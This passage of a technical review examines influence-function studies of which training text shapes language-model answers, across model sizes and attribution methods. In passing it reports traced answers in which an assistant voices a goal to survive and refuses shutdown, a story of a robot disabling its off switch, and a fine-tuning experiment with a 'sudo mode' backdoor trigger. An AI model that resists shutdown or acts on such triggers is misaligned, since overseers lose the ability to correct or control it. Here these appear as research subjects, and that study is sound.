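Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient for that layer's parameters alone. The researchers could therefore see how much each layer contributed, or leave out some layers and rank the passages again.

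In the largest model, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally to influence when averaged over the top 500 passages for each of 50 queries, but the split varied considerably by type of query. For famous quotations and simple facts, influence was mostly in the upper layers, while for arithmetic, code and translation it was mostly in the middle. Answers in which the assistant talked like a dangerous AI also drew mainly on the middle layers, with some influence in the lowest and highest layers. The smallest model showed a roughly similar division, but without a clear pattern for arithmetic and code. The researchers suspect this is because it is less capable at those tasks.

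They then divided the largest model into thirds and ranked passages by the influence in one third at a time. For the query in which the assistant says its goal is to become super intelligent and "survive and thrive", the top passages were:

- **Upper third:** a management text about companies that must learn quickly in order to "survive and thrive".
- **Middle third:** the article about a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee.
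- **Lower third:** a piece about surveillance and fake video that contains the word "superintelligent".

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the middle layers tend to give the most abstract matches, while the upper and lower layers tend to give matches based on shared wording. The management text is a clear case of surface overlap because it has nothing to do with AI. The piece on fake video is harder to classify because it also describes a hypothetical AI that turns against the leaders of the regime that trained it.

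The layers differ more clearly on the inflation query. The top passages for the upper and lower thirds of the layers both name the Consumer Price Index, which is the answer. The top passage for the middle third discusses trade deficits, consumer confidence and house prices without naming the index. It is on the right general subject but does not explain how economists measure inflation, so a more thematic match is not always more useful.

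The researchers published these restricted rankings for only two queries, with one passage for each third, and only for the largest model. To save computation, they reranked just the 10,000 passages with the highest overall scores for each query, so a passage with strong influence in the middle layers could be missing if other layers canceled out that influence. The results suggest which layers produce a large model's thematic matches. The smallest model's middle layers might also rank thematic passages highly, with the other layers outweighing them, but testing this would require the same rankings for that model.

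All of these figures leave out the attention layers. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), Vitel and Chhabra compared layers by how well their influence scores identified bad training examples. In the largest model they tested, with 7 billion parameters, early and middle attention layers worked best on most tasks. Finding mislabeled examples is a different problem from finding thematic matches, but the result is a reason to repeat the 2023 layer comparison with attention included.

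## Later studies of other models

To repeat the 2023 comparison on other models, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same text. At each size, they would score the same passages for their influence on the same answers, then judge whether the highest-scoring passages share wording or subject matter with the answer. None of the main follow-up studies does all of this, but several do part of it. Most of their results support Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on exact wording. There is much less evidence that larger models draw on more distant themes.

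### Influence rankings at 7 and 35 billion parameters

The follow-up closest in method is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They applied EK-FAC to two Command R models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They scored 5 million passages of 512 tokens and, like Grosse and colleagues, counted influence only through the MLP layers.

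Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math problems. The math problems were of kinds the model solved at least 80 percent of the time. Each model's scores are for answers it wrote itself, which avoids a weakness of the 2023 study, where the smallest model received scores for a refusal it probably could not have written. However, the two models' answers to the same question usually differ in wording, which could itself change the ranking.

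Within each model, the researchers tested whether a passage's influence depended on the wording of a question or the method needed to answer it. Twenty problems asked for the slope of the line through two points, with different numbers each time. If a passage helps because it teaches the method, it should help with all twenty. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the 5 million passages' influence scores for one slope problem had an average correlation of 0.32 with their scores for another. The researchers also wrote control questions that looked similar but required no calculation. One stated that a line's slope was −22 and then asked for the slope. Scores for that question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for the real slope problems.

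Shared vocabulary explains little of the agreement between slope problems, though layout explains some of it. Two of the larger model's answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two of the smaller model's answers with the same steps and result but different line breaks had a correlation of only 0.55. For linear equations, which only the larger model could solve reliably, Ruis and colleagues concluded that superficial similarities could account for most of the correlation.

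Ruis and colleagues briefly compare the two model sizes. On the 36 questions given to both models, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically. Even the smaller model's scores for two different factual questions had a slightly higher average correlation, 0.06. They connect this result to the 2023 finding, because the two models evidently draw on very different passages.

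A correlation near zero shows that the two models' rankings differ, but not that the larger model's passages are more abstract. Errors in the scores could also lower the correlation. If every passage had the same effect on both models, independent errors would have to make up 98 percent of the variation in each model's scores to bring the correlation down to 0.02. That is a lot, but the larger model's rankings do appear to contain some noise. For one slope problem, its top passage was a timetable of a lunar eclipse in Kiribati. The researchers noticed seemingly irrelevant passages in the larger model's rankings but not in the smaller model's.

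The missing control is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. If two models of the same size also agreed at only 0.02, the result would not be evidence that size matters. This is plausible, since *Under the Influence* notes that influence functions are sensitive to randomness in training.

The slope problems offer a better comparison, because both models answered the same twenty and could solve them. The researchers looked through the top 100 passages for each problem for ones that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. (For this step they first divided each score by the size of the passage's gradient, to reduce noise.)

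| | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one such passage in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances of such passages | 38 | 51 |
| Different passages | 18 | 8 |
| Average appearances per passage | 2.1 | 6.4 |

The larger model used fewer passages and used each for about three times as many problems. This could be because it had learned the method in a more general form, or because it laid out its answers more uniformly, since matching layouts raise the correlation. In either case, the smaller model was already drawing on explanations of the method for most of the problems. When both models can do a task, the difference between them looks much smaller than the 2023 contrast between a lawsuit about elevator clips and a worked calculation. But the smaller Command R model is slightly larger than the second-smallest model in the 2023 study, so the comparison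 can't show what happens below a billion parameters.

The researchers also measured how often the answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 passages. It did so 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They attribute the gap to the questions, and it probably isn't an effect of model size. They had chosen facts so that each model got half of them right, which meant asking the larger model about more obscure ones, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

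### Passages that state a fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared more model sizes and far more queries in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of 365 million web passages, using the same text order for all three. The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

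Their method, TrackStar, is related to influence functions. Unlike EK-FAC, it compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, includes the attention layers, and scales every gradient to the same length so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 0.365 on the researchers' main measure of relevance, while plain gradient products scored 0.064. A difference between two studies' results could therefore easily come from their methods, but this study used the same method at every model size.

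The measure is the mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact. A query scores 1 if that passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. To compare model sizes, the researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated each fact.

The score rose with model size and during training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. This is much stronger evidence of a size trend than the hired readers' notes from 2023, because it comes from thousands of queries and doesn't depend on human judgment of relevance. It also covers simple facts, for which the 2023 study showed little difference between sizes, possibly because its smallest model was five times as large as the smallest one here.

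The result also partly answers the objection that small models have crude influential passages only because the answer is too hard for them. Difficulty could explain the trend, since the 154-million-parameter model got 16 percent of all the facts in the collection right, against 32 percent for the largest. But when the researchers split the largest model's queries by whether it answered correctly, the relevant sentences did not rank lower for the facts it got wrong, which scored slightly higher than those it got right (0.379 against 0.358). The same might not hold for a paragraph-long refusal, which a small model could fail to represent at all.

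It is less clear whether the trend reflects greater abstraction. A sentence stating that Carleton College is in the United States is relevant to the query, but it also shares nearly all the query's important words. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks text by shared words, scored 0.592 at finding such sentences, much better than TrackStar. A rise in this measure therefore shows that influential text becomes more relevant, but not that it shares fewer words with the query. The overlap may even increase.

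The 8-billion-parameter model's top passages also had plenty of surface overlap with the queries. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. For the birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest, it was an article about a different Jean-Baptiste, who had turned a Stanley Kubrick film into animated images. Some matches were less direct. The top passage for "Disneyland is named after" explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same kind of relation but about a different place. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, so a reader could guess the answer.

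Such passages can affect a model more than a plain statement of the fact. Chang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for one step on a single passage at a time. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.90 percent for TrackStar's top ten sentences and 0.52 percent for sentences known to state the fact. A biography of the wrong Alemayehu may still teach the model that people with that name tend to be Ethiopian, which is useful when the model has no information about the right Alemayehu.

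### Gradients of texts with the same meaning

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared texts with altered copies of themselves, so nobody had to judge what a passage and a query have in common. They made six versions of each of 1,000 educational web texts. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. For the other three, they replaced about 5 percent of the characters, deleted about 5 percent of the words, or capitalized every other character. These changes alter a text's form but leave its meaning largely intact.

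For each model, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the original text and on each copy, then measured the angle between them with cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') = \frac{g(x)^\top g(x')}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\, \lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means training on either text would move the parameters in the same direction, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. The baseline was pairs of unrelated English texts.

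In weaker models, several kinds of altered copy were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English text was, and some were less similar. Training on a German translation, for example, moved such a model in a direction less similar to the original's than training on an unrelated English text did. In more capable models, the copies were consistently more similar to the original than unrelated texts were. Within one family of models, the researchers also measured how reliably the similarity score distinguished copies from unrelated texts. The score did no better than chance early in training but improved as training continued, and larger models reached any given level of reliability in fewer steps.

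This is close to a direct test of the 2023 claim about wording. The influence formula multiplies two gradients, so when two texts produce similar gradients, training on one usually helps the model predict the other. The experiment keeps the meaning nearly constant and varies the surface form. It uses far more texts than the 2023 translation test and includes a baseline of unrelated text, which that test lacked. It also includes English copies with odd capitals. If a small model fails to match these with the original English texts, its poor grasp of German can't be the reason.

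Kazdan and colleagues describe the change with a simple model of the gradient, which splits it into three parts:

$$g(x) = \mu + \delta_z + \xi_x$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gradient over all texts, $\delta_z$ depends on the meaning $z$, and $\xi_x$ depends on the particular form of text $x$. They then define $\rho$ as the share of the variation around the average that comes from meaning:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \delta_z \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x) - \mu \rVert^2}$$

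If the average squared length of the meaning part is 1 and that of the form part is 4, then $\rho$ is 0.2. If the form parts of two versions are unrelated, their expected similarity after subtracting $\mu$ is about $\rho$. In these terms, the claim that larger models depend less on wording means that $\rho$ rises with model size. The experiment doesn't measure $\rho$ exactly, because the researchers compared whole gradients without subtracting the shared average $\mu$, which can make unrelated texts look similar.

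Plain similarity also differs from influence because it leaves out the curvature matrix, which could distort the comparison between sizes. For example, suppose a model has two parameters. The first mostly captures whether a text is in English, which matters for very many training passages, so its curvature is 100. The second captures the topic and has a curvature of 1. An English text might have the gradient (10, 1), an unrelated English text (10, −1), and a German translation of the first text (0, 1).

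| Compared with the original | Cosine similarity | Product with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated English text | 0.98 | 0 |
| German translation | 0.10 | 1 |

The unrelated text is far closer to the original by cosine similarity. When the curvature is included, the shared language counts for much less, and only the translation has any influence. A weak model could therefore respond to meaning even if cosine similarity doesn't show it, because the model's language-related gradients are so large. But the 2023 translation test included the curvature and still found almost no influence across languages in the smallest model, which suggests that the size of these gradients isn't the whole explanation. Scoring the thousand texts with EK-FAC would help settle the question.

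The experiment by Kazdan and colleagues also does not test whether larger models produce similar gradients for two different stories about wanting to survive. A text and its translation express the same content, while the man dying in the desert and the assistant refusing to be shut down share, at most, a general predicament. A simple test would compare pairs of stories that have the same plot but different characters, settings and vocabulary with pairs that have the same vocabulary but different plots.

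The researchers were concerned about wasted training data. If a capable model learns nearly the same thing from a text and its translation, a collection of documents contains fewer useful examples for that model than for a weak one. To test the consequences, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited sets of repeated documents, and the repetition hurt the larger models' performance more. They used exact repeats as a stand-in for translations because they couldn't train models large enough to recognize translations as duplicates, so the experiment doesn't add to the evidence about meaning.

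### Consistent effects of whole datasets

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, report that training data generally affects small and large models in similar ways, which seems to contradict the other results. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. They then measured each model's average loss on six test sets.

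Datasets that gave a small model an unusually low loss on a test set usually did the same for the largest model. The correlation was high even for a model with 57 million parameters, trained with 1/175 of the computing power used for the largest. It was weaker for the factual question sets SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest model. On some multiple-choice tests, small models whose accuracy was no better than random guessing still had losses that closely followed the largest model's.

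Khaddaj and colleagues measured a different quantity from the 2023 study. They compared the effects of whole datasets, while Grosse and colleagues compared the rankings of single passages. A medical dataset would help a small model on medical questions by teaching it the vocabulary, and a large model by teaching it the facts as well. Both would do better than if they had trained on sports news, even if they learned most from different pages.

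A simple calculation shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose that a passage's effect on a model is the sum of two parts. One is the average effect of the dataset it belongs to, which is the same for small and large models and has a variance of 1 across datasets. The other is specific to the passage, has a variance of 49, and is unrelated between the two models. The correlation between the models for single passages is then

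$$\frac{1}{1 + 49} = 0.02,$$

which happens to be the figure that Ruis and colleagues found. Now average over 10,000 passages from each dataset. The variance of the passage-specific part falls to 49/10,000, or 0.0049, and the correlation between the models becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.0049} \approx 0.995.$$

The ranking of datasets from best to worst could thus be almost the same for small and large models, even if the rankings of individual passages were almost unrelated. The real effects of passages don't add up this neatly, but the example shows that both findings can be true.

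The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained had 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest in the 2023 study. If thematic influence becomes common only at several billion parameters, their experiment would not have detected it.

They did compare single training examples in one setting, image recognition, where the examples that most helped or hurt a prediction largely overlapped between small and large networks. They also used the scores from small networks to predict how the largest one would respond to different training sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the predictions correlated at 0.21 with the actual outcomes when the scores came from the largest network itself, and at 0.19 when they came from networks a thousand times smaller.

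This is evidence against the idea that influential examples must change as any neural network grows, but it is weaker evidence about language models. A small image network may already recognize the features that matter for its task, while a small language model can't represent much of what a long text means. The low correlations also mean that the scores leave most of the behavior unexplained, even for the largest network.

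*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which studied grammar in a model with 67 million parameters, cites both findings without treating them as conflicting. The researchers hope their method will remain valid for larger models because data affects models of different sizes in correlated ways. They also expect that in larger models, the influential sentences would share less wording with the query.

### Grammar, copying and short word sequences

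*Under the Influence* (November 2026) provides the newest evidence of a size trend. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture and examined which grammatical structures appeared in text with high influence scores. For reflexives, such as "himself" and "herself", this text contained more related structures as scale increased. To predict a reflexive, a model has to identify the earlier noun it refers to, which may be several words away.

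The researchers expected less change for sentences such as "There is a problem", which a model can largely handle by recognizing a sequence of words. If so, whether influence becomes more abstract depends on what the model is predicting, as the famous quotations in the 2023 study also suggested. But *Under the Influence* trained each model only once, and its models were very small, so the pattern needs confirmation.

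Copying is a clear case in which the useful text stays much the same. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to trace the training data behind particular parts of a model. They focused on induction heads, which are attention-layer components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Zorald Pfaff" and later "Zorald", an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely. They mainly studied four models from Pythia, a series of open models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

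The text that most influenced the formation of induction heads was highly repetitive, including computer markup, database entries and meaningless strings of repeated letters. Induction heads formed more slowly when the researchers masked the training signal from these passages, and faster when they repeated the passages. Doing the same with randomly chosen passages had little effect.

They then took the passages that were most influential for the smallest model, had another language model describe their patterns, and generated artificial text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised a standard measure of induction-head strength by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. For the 160-million-parameter model, text based on its own influential passages raised the measure less, by under 3 percent.

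This suggests that what helps one size learn to copy also helps the others, at least among very small models. It isn't evidence against the 2023 trend, because copying inherently concerns the surface of a text. Chen and colleagues also computed scores for two larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined these models' top passages only by reading them, without retraining, and did not test whether the passages became more abstract with model size.

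*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) offers a possible reason why small models depend on shared phrases. The study compared language models' word probabilities during training with those of n-gram models, which predict a word only from the few words before it. The language models most resembled n-gram models that use very short sequences early in training, and n-gram models that use longer sequences later on. The researchers suggest that smaller models may have to keep relying on short sequences because they have less capacity, while larger ones can go on to learn more complex relations. That would fit the 2023 finding that passages with "continue existing" were influential for the smallest model, though the 2025 study didn't trace any predictions to training passages.

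Larger models may retain much of this dependence on wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that shared words affect internal representations at every depth, across architectures and training methods. It also describes a region in the middle of the network where representations capture both wording and meaning poorly. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that the middle layers gave the most abstract matches. The two results may be compatible, because the 2023 finding concerns how training on a passage changes a model's parameters, while the later one concerns how a model represents a sentence. Still, the later result is a reason not to assume that the middle layers hold a clean representation of meaning.

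### Which sizes and answers the studies cover

The studies differ greatly in scale and method. The models studied in 2023 ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

| Study | Language model sizes | What the researchers compared | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 and 35 billion | Influence of the same 5 million passages | Very different scores, and a few passages on method reused more often |
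| Chang and colleagues | 154 million to 8 billion | Rank of sentences that state a fact | Higher rank |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Several model families | Gradients of texts and altered copies | More similar |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 40 to 760 million | Average loss after training on ten datasets | Mostly the same pattern |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 to 160 million | Effect of repetitive text on induction heads | Same kind of text helps |
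| *Under the Influence* | Small GPT-2-style models | Grammar of high-scoring text | More related structures for reflexives |

Among the later researchers, only Ruis and colleagues ranked passages for a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and they used just two model sizes. The 2023 study's most striking thematic matches came from a 52-billion-parameter model, so none of the later researchers have checked them at a comparable size.

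The choice of which answers to trace is a bigger limitation for the claim about AI. These researchers traced facts, calculations, grammar and copying, but none of them compared model sizes on an answer in which an assistant talks about its own goals or its wish to keep running. Research from outside Anthropic supports the trend in wording, but the evidence involving stories about lonely computers still comes from a single study.

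Researchers can now test those stories on other models without a company's private data. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, indexed the complete public training text of the SmolLM models, whose sizes include 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how closely the models' output resembles that text, which doesn't show what influenced the output. Other researchers could use the same text to score the shutdown refusal at both sizes and publish the full rankings, but they would need larger open models to match the sizes at which the 2023 study found its clearest examples.

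## Whether influence scores predict the effect of training

Repeating the 2023 comparison on open models would settle little if influence scores did not accurately predict the effect of training. Each score predicts how much one more copy of a passage would raise an answer's log probability. Researchers can check these predictions on small models by changing the training data. The predictions often fail this check for neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether the scores or the check is at fault.

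### Why the classical formula fails

The classical derivation assumes that a single parameter setting minimizes the average loss. A large network usually has many such settings. Suppose a model predicts a number by adding its two parameters, and the right answer is 10. Any pair that sums to 10 fits perfectly, including (5, 5) and (8, 2), and the pair that training finds depends on where it starts. With a squared-error loss, the curvature matrix is

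$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, because the loss is completely flat along the line of solutions. The influence formula needs that inverse, so it breaks down.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches the minimum, where every slope is zero. Developers usually stop earlier, to save money or to keep the model from fitting quirks of its training data. If someone removes a passage and trains such a model further, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than the removal. Curvature can also be negative away from a minimum, and dividing by a negative curvature would make a helpful passage look harmful.

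Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the scores describe a different experiment, which starts from the trained parameters, discourages large changes to them and doesn't continue the unfinished training. The other two are errors in the method, which treats a curved response as a straight line and inverts the curvature matrix only approximately. In tests on regression, images and text, the differences in the experiment explained most of the mismatch. For most networks, the two errors were at least ten times smaller.

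### The experiment that the scores describe

Bae and colleagues called the outcome of this other experiment the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are optimal. The PBRF for adding a passage $z_m$ is

$$\theta^s(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 \right].$$

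The term $D_i$ penalizes changes to the model's predictions on training passage $i$. For a language model, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, summed over the passage's tokens. If the trained model gave "cat" a probability of 70 percent and "dog" 30 percent, the penalty is zero if those probabilities stay the same, 0.028 if they change to 80 and 20 percent, and 0.082 if they change to 50 and 50 percent. The penalty doesn't depend on which word came next in the training text.

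The term with $\varepsilon$ moves the model toward predicting the added passage better. The last term penalizes changes to the parameters themselves, and $\lambda$ is the same damping constant used in the EK-FAC calculation.

This objective avoids both problems with the classical one. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the trained parameters are the exact minimum however early training stopped, because staying put costs nothing. The last term makes that minimum unique. Differentiating as before gives

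$$\frac{d\theta^s}{d\varepsilon} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. This is the damped formula that the 2023 study used.

Bae and colleagues tested five kinds of network on handwritten digits. In each of 20 trials, they deleted one random training image and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under retraining and under the PBRF. The table gives the correlations.

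| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, many of the retraining correlations could be due to chance. Deleting one random image also changes a network very little, so other effects of retraining can easily hide that change. Still, the scores predicted the PBRF well but hardly predicted the results of retraining. In a small transformer trained on text, the largest part of this mismatch came from stopping training early, which developers of large language models also do.

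A high influence score means that training the finished model on one more copy of a passage would make the answer more likely. It doesn't measure what the passage contributed when the model first read it. A thousand robot stories might teach a model early in training how machines in fiction plead for their lives, and by the end another such story could add almost nothing. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, draw the same distinction between past contribution and future value. They also treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of data as separate changes, and argue that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another.

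Adding up the influence scores of individual stories about dangerous AI may poorly predict the effect of removing all of them from the training data, because the error from the linear approximation grew sharply in experiments by Bae and colleagues as they removed more examples.

### What the 2023 study checked

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF because retraining a language model for each passage would have taken too much compute and measured something different. They began with small networks trained on two regression datasets and three image collections. For each of ten test examples, they scored 500 random training points and compared the scores with a direct calculation of the PBRF. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the slower LiSSA method did, and both matched it better than plain gradient products, which leave out the curvature matrix.

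The same pattern held for the one language model the researchers tested, which had 810 million parameters. The test used five queries: the shutdown and paperclip answers, the bullet and inflation questions, and a question about Canada's prime minister. They could only approximate the PBRF for a model of that size, by running many optimization steps, so some of the disagreement may come from that approximation.

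The top passages from the two approaches also differed. Plain gradient products ranked instructions for a paper craft project first for the shutdown refusal and a glossary of car damage first for inflation. Only 10 of their top 50 passages for inflation contained a relevant keyword, compared with 36 for EK-FAC. The curvature matrix clearly matters, at least for the smallest model.

The researchers reported no comparison with the PBRF for the three larger models. The scores at 52 billion parameters also rely on the coarser, block-diagonal version of EK-FAC, which they tested only at 810 million. The most striking passages come from the 52-billion-parameter model, so the claim about size depends on scores that nobody validated at that size.

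The validation also used random training points, whereas the published lists contain the highest scorers among 10 million passages. The chance that 500 random passages include even one of the top ten is about 1 in 2,000. Extreme scores are more likely than ordinary ones to contain large errors, because a large error can lift a passage to the top. If true effects and errors both followed bell curves of equal width, scores would correlate with true effects at 0.71, but on average only half of a top passage's score would reflect its true effect. That share would be smaller if errors had heavier tails than true effects and larger if they had lighter tails, and a good average correlation is compatible with all of these cases.

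### A critical test on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those. They then asked whether the highest-scoring training example for a response belonged to the expected category:

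- In the harmful-data task, they mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, then traced a harmful response.
- In the class task, they traced answers to training examples with the same emotion, grammatical operation or type of arithmetic.
- In the backdoor task, they trained the model to misbehave after phrases such as "sudo mode", then looked for examples with the same phrase.

They compared RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal states are for two texts, with three gradient-based methods: LiSSA, plain gradient products and a fast approximation called DataInf. The ranges below cover both models, and those in the middle column also cover all three gradient-based methods.

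| Task | Gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, half of the training set | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the training set | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Emotion | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Grammatical operation | 14.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic | 94.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one phrase | 72.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five phrases | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

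In one example, two of the methods picked an explanation of linear regression as influential for a request about insider trading. When harmful examples made up 8 percent of the data, all three methods did worse on Llama 2 than the 8 percent that random picking would achieve. Purely random errors wouldn't push the results below chance. A few ordinary examples probably had such large gradients that they topped the list for almost every query.

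The first of the three causes Li and colleagues give is approximation error. They argue that when a curvature matrix has few steep directions, its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so curvature has little effect and the method reduces to comparing gradients. This fits their results, in which LiSSA and plain gradient products were nearly identical. The argument is weaker in general, because training gradients may lie mostly in the few steep directions. With damping of 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies the part of a gradient in a direction with curvature 10 by about 0.1, and the part in a flat direction by 10. Curvature evidently did matter in the 2023 study.

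The second cause they propose is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated while RepSim's stayed high.

The third objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data each moved the parameters a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. Distance didn't predict behavior here, though an influence score also depends on direction. It multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on an answer.

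A larger problem with the tests is that they define an influential example as one of the same kind as the test example. RepSim is designed to find texts of the same kind, so it has an advantage whether or not those texts affected the response. Li and colleagues partly addressed this in the class task by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. All the methods did about equally well for arithmetic, but RepSim's selections gave better results for emotion and grammar, which is evidence that the gradient-based methods missed useful examples.

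### Whether the criticism applies to pretraining

These experiments did not test EK-FAC, the method used in the 2023 study. They also trained only a small added set of parameters, on datasets of at most about a thousand examples. Grosse and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning is harder to analyze than pretraining, because many parameter settings fit the small dataset and which one the model ends up with depends on how the optimizer behaves. The exact accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about pretraining.

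Two of the difficulties do apply to pretraining, which also stops before convergence and uses data in which most subjects are rare. The gradient-based methods became much less accurate as harmful examples became scarcer, and stories about computers facing shutdown must make up far less than 8 percent of a collection of web text.

Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of EK-FAC in pretraining, which Matlin and colleagues describe. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find documents that made toxic output more likely. Removing the top-scoring 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text in general.

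The document scores reflected shared function words such as "the", isolated extreme tokens in harmless text, and toxic text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic queries and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. Penalizing those tokens, about 2 percent of the total, during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters.

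So the scores did contain information about the effect of training, but ranking whole documents largely hid it. The 2023 lists rank whole passages. A passage that teaches a model to write plain first-person sentences could raise the probability of the text of the shutdown refusal without making the model more inclined to refuse. Its score would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the passage caused the refusal.

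### Better estimates since 2023

Unrolled differentiation drops the assumption of convergence by following the effect of a passage through the whole training run. Write $\delta_k$ for the rate at which the parameters at step $k$ respond to extra weight on the passage, and $\eta$ for the size of each training step. Differentiating one step of ordinary gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,\delta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(z_m, \theta_k),$$

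where the last term applies only at steps that include the passage. In a direction with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.1, later training shrinks the passage's effect by 10 percent per step, leaving 12 percent after 20 steps. In a flat direction the effect persists. If the passage appeared at every step and nothing else changed, $\delta$ would settle at $-H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is the classical formula.

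Following every step of a long training run would take a great deal of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as statistically steady within each. If the developers had saved the model at several points, this would help distinguish the effect of a robot story seen early in training from the effect of adding another copy at the end.

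Other work improves the curvature step. Grosse and colleagues had pointed out that EK-FAC is so fast that researchers could use more computation to improve accuracy. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) does this with an iterative method called ASTRA. A more accurate inverse would bring scores closer to the PBRF, but it can't remove the differences between the PBRF and retraining.

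Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. The methods used gradients, internal states, separate embedding models (which turn texts into vectors that reflect their meaning) or shared words. Scores for the training data agreed moderately between methods of the same type and little between methods of different types. RepSim and influence functions may therefore have agreed poorly in the earlier criticism partly because they measure different things. Even when two methods agree, they may not be accurate, because both can make the same error.

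If larger models draw on more abstract text, gradient scores should agree less with word overlap and more with embeddings as models grow. Schoenegger and Roth found that agreement between these types of score depended on the task but stayed consistent across model sizes. This counts slightly against the size trend, but the evidence is indirect because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has most of its concepts.

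### Errors that could imitate the size trend

Influence scores can be inaccurate at every model size without creating a trend across sizes. An error that changes with size is a more serious worry, because it could make the small model's lists of influential training text look crude. The table separates what researchers have documented from what is still inference.

| Possible source | Documented | Inference |
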